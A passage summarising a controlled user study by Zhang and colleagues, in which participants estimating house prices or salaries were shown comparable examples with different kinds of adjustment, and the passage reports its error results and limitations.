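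Zhang and colleagues then ran a controlled study with 330 people, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation: comparables alone, comparables with a linear regression, comparables with simple linear adjustments, or comparables with the stepwise adjustments. After four practice cases with feedback, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Each participant saw one to four comparables, depending on the case.

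People who saw the stepwise adjustments made significantly smaller errors than the other groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). The other three groups did about equally well, so neither the regression nor the linear adjustments clearly improved on comparables alone.

The study shows that good adjustments make neighbours more useful for estimating a true value. It did not test whether neighbours help people predict a model's output. Every group saw neighbours, so the study also cannot show how much they help compared with having none.

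Participants made fewer errors with two comparable houses than with one, but more with four than with three (p = 0.0014). Although houses with six listed attributes take longer to compare than photographs, this result is a reason to test a display of ten neighbours against a shorter one.
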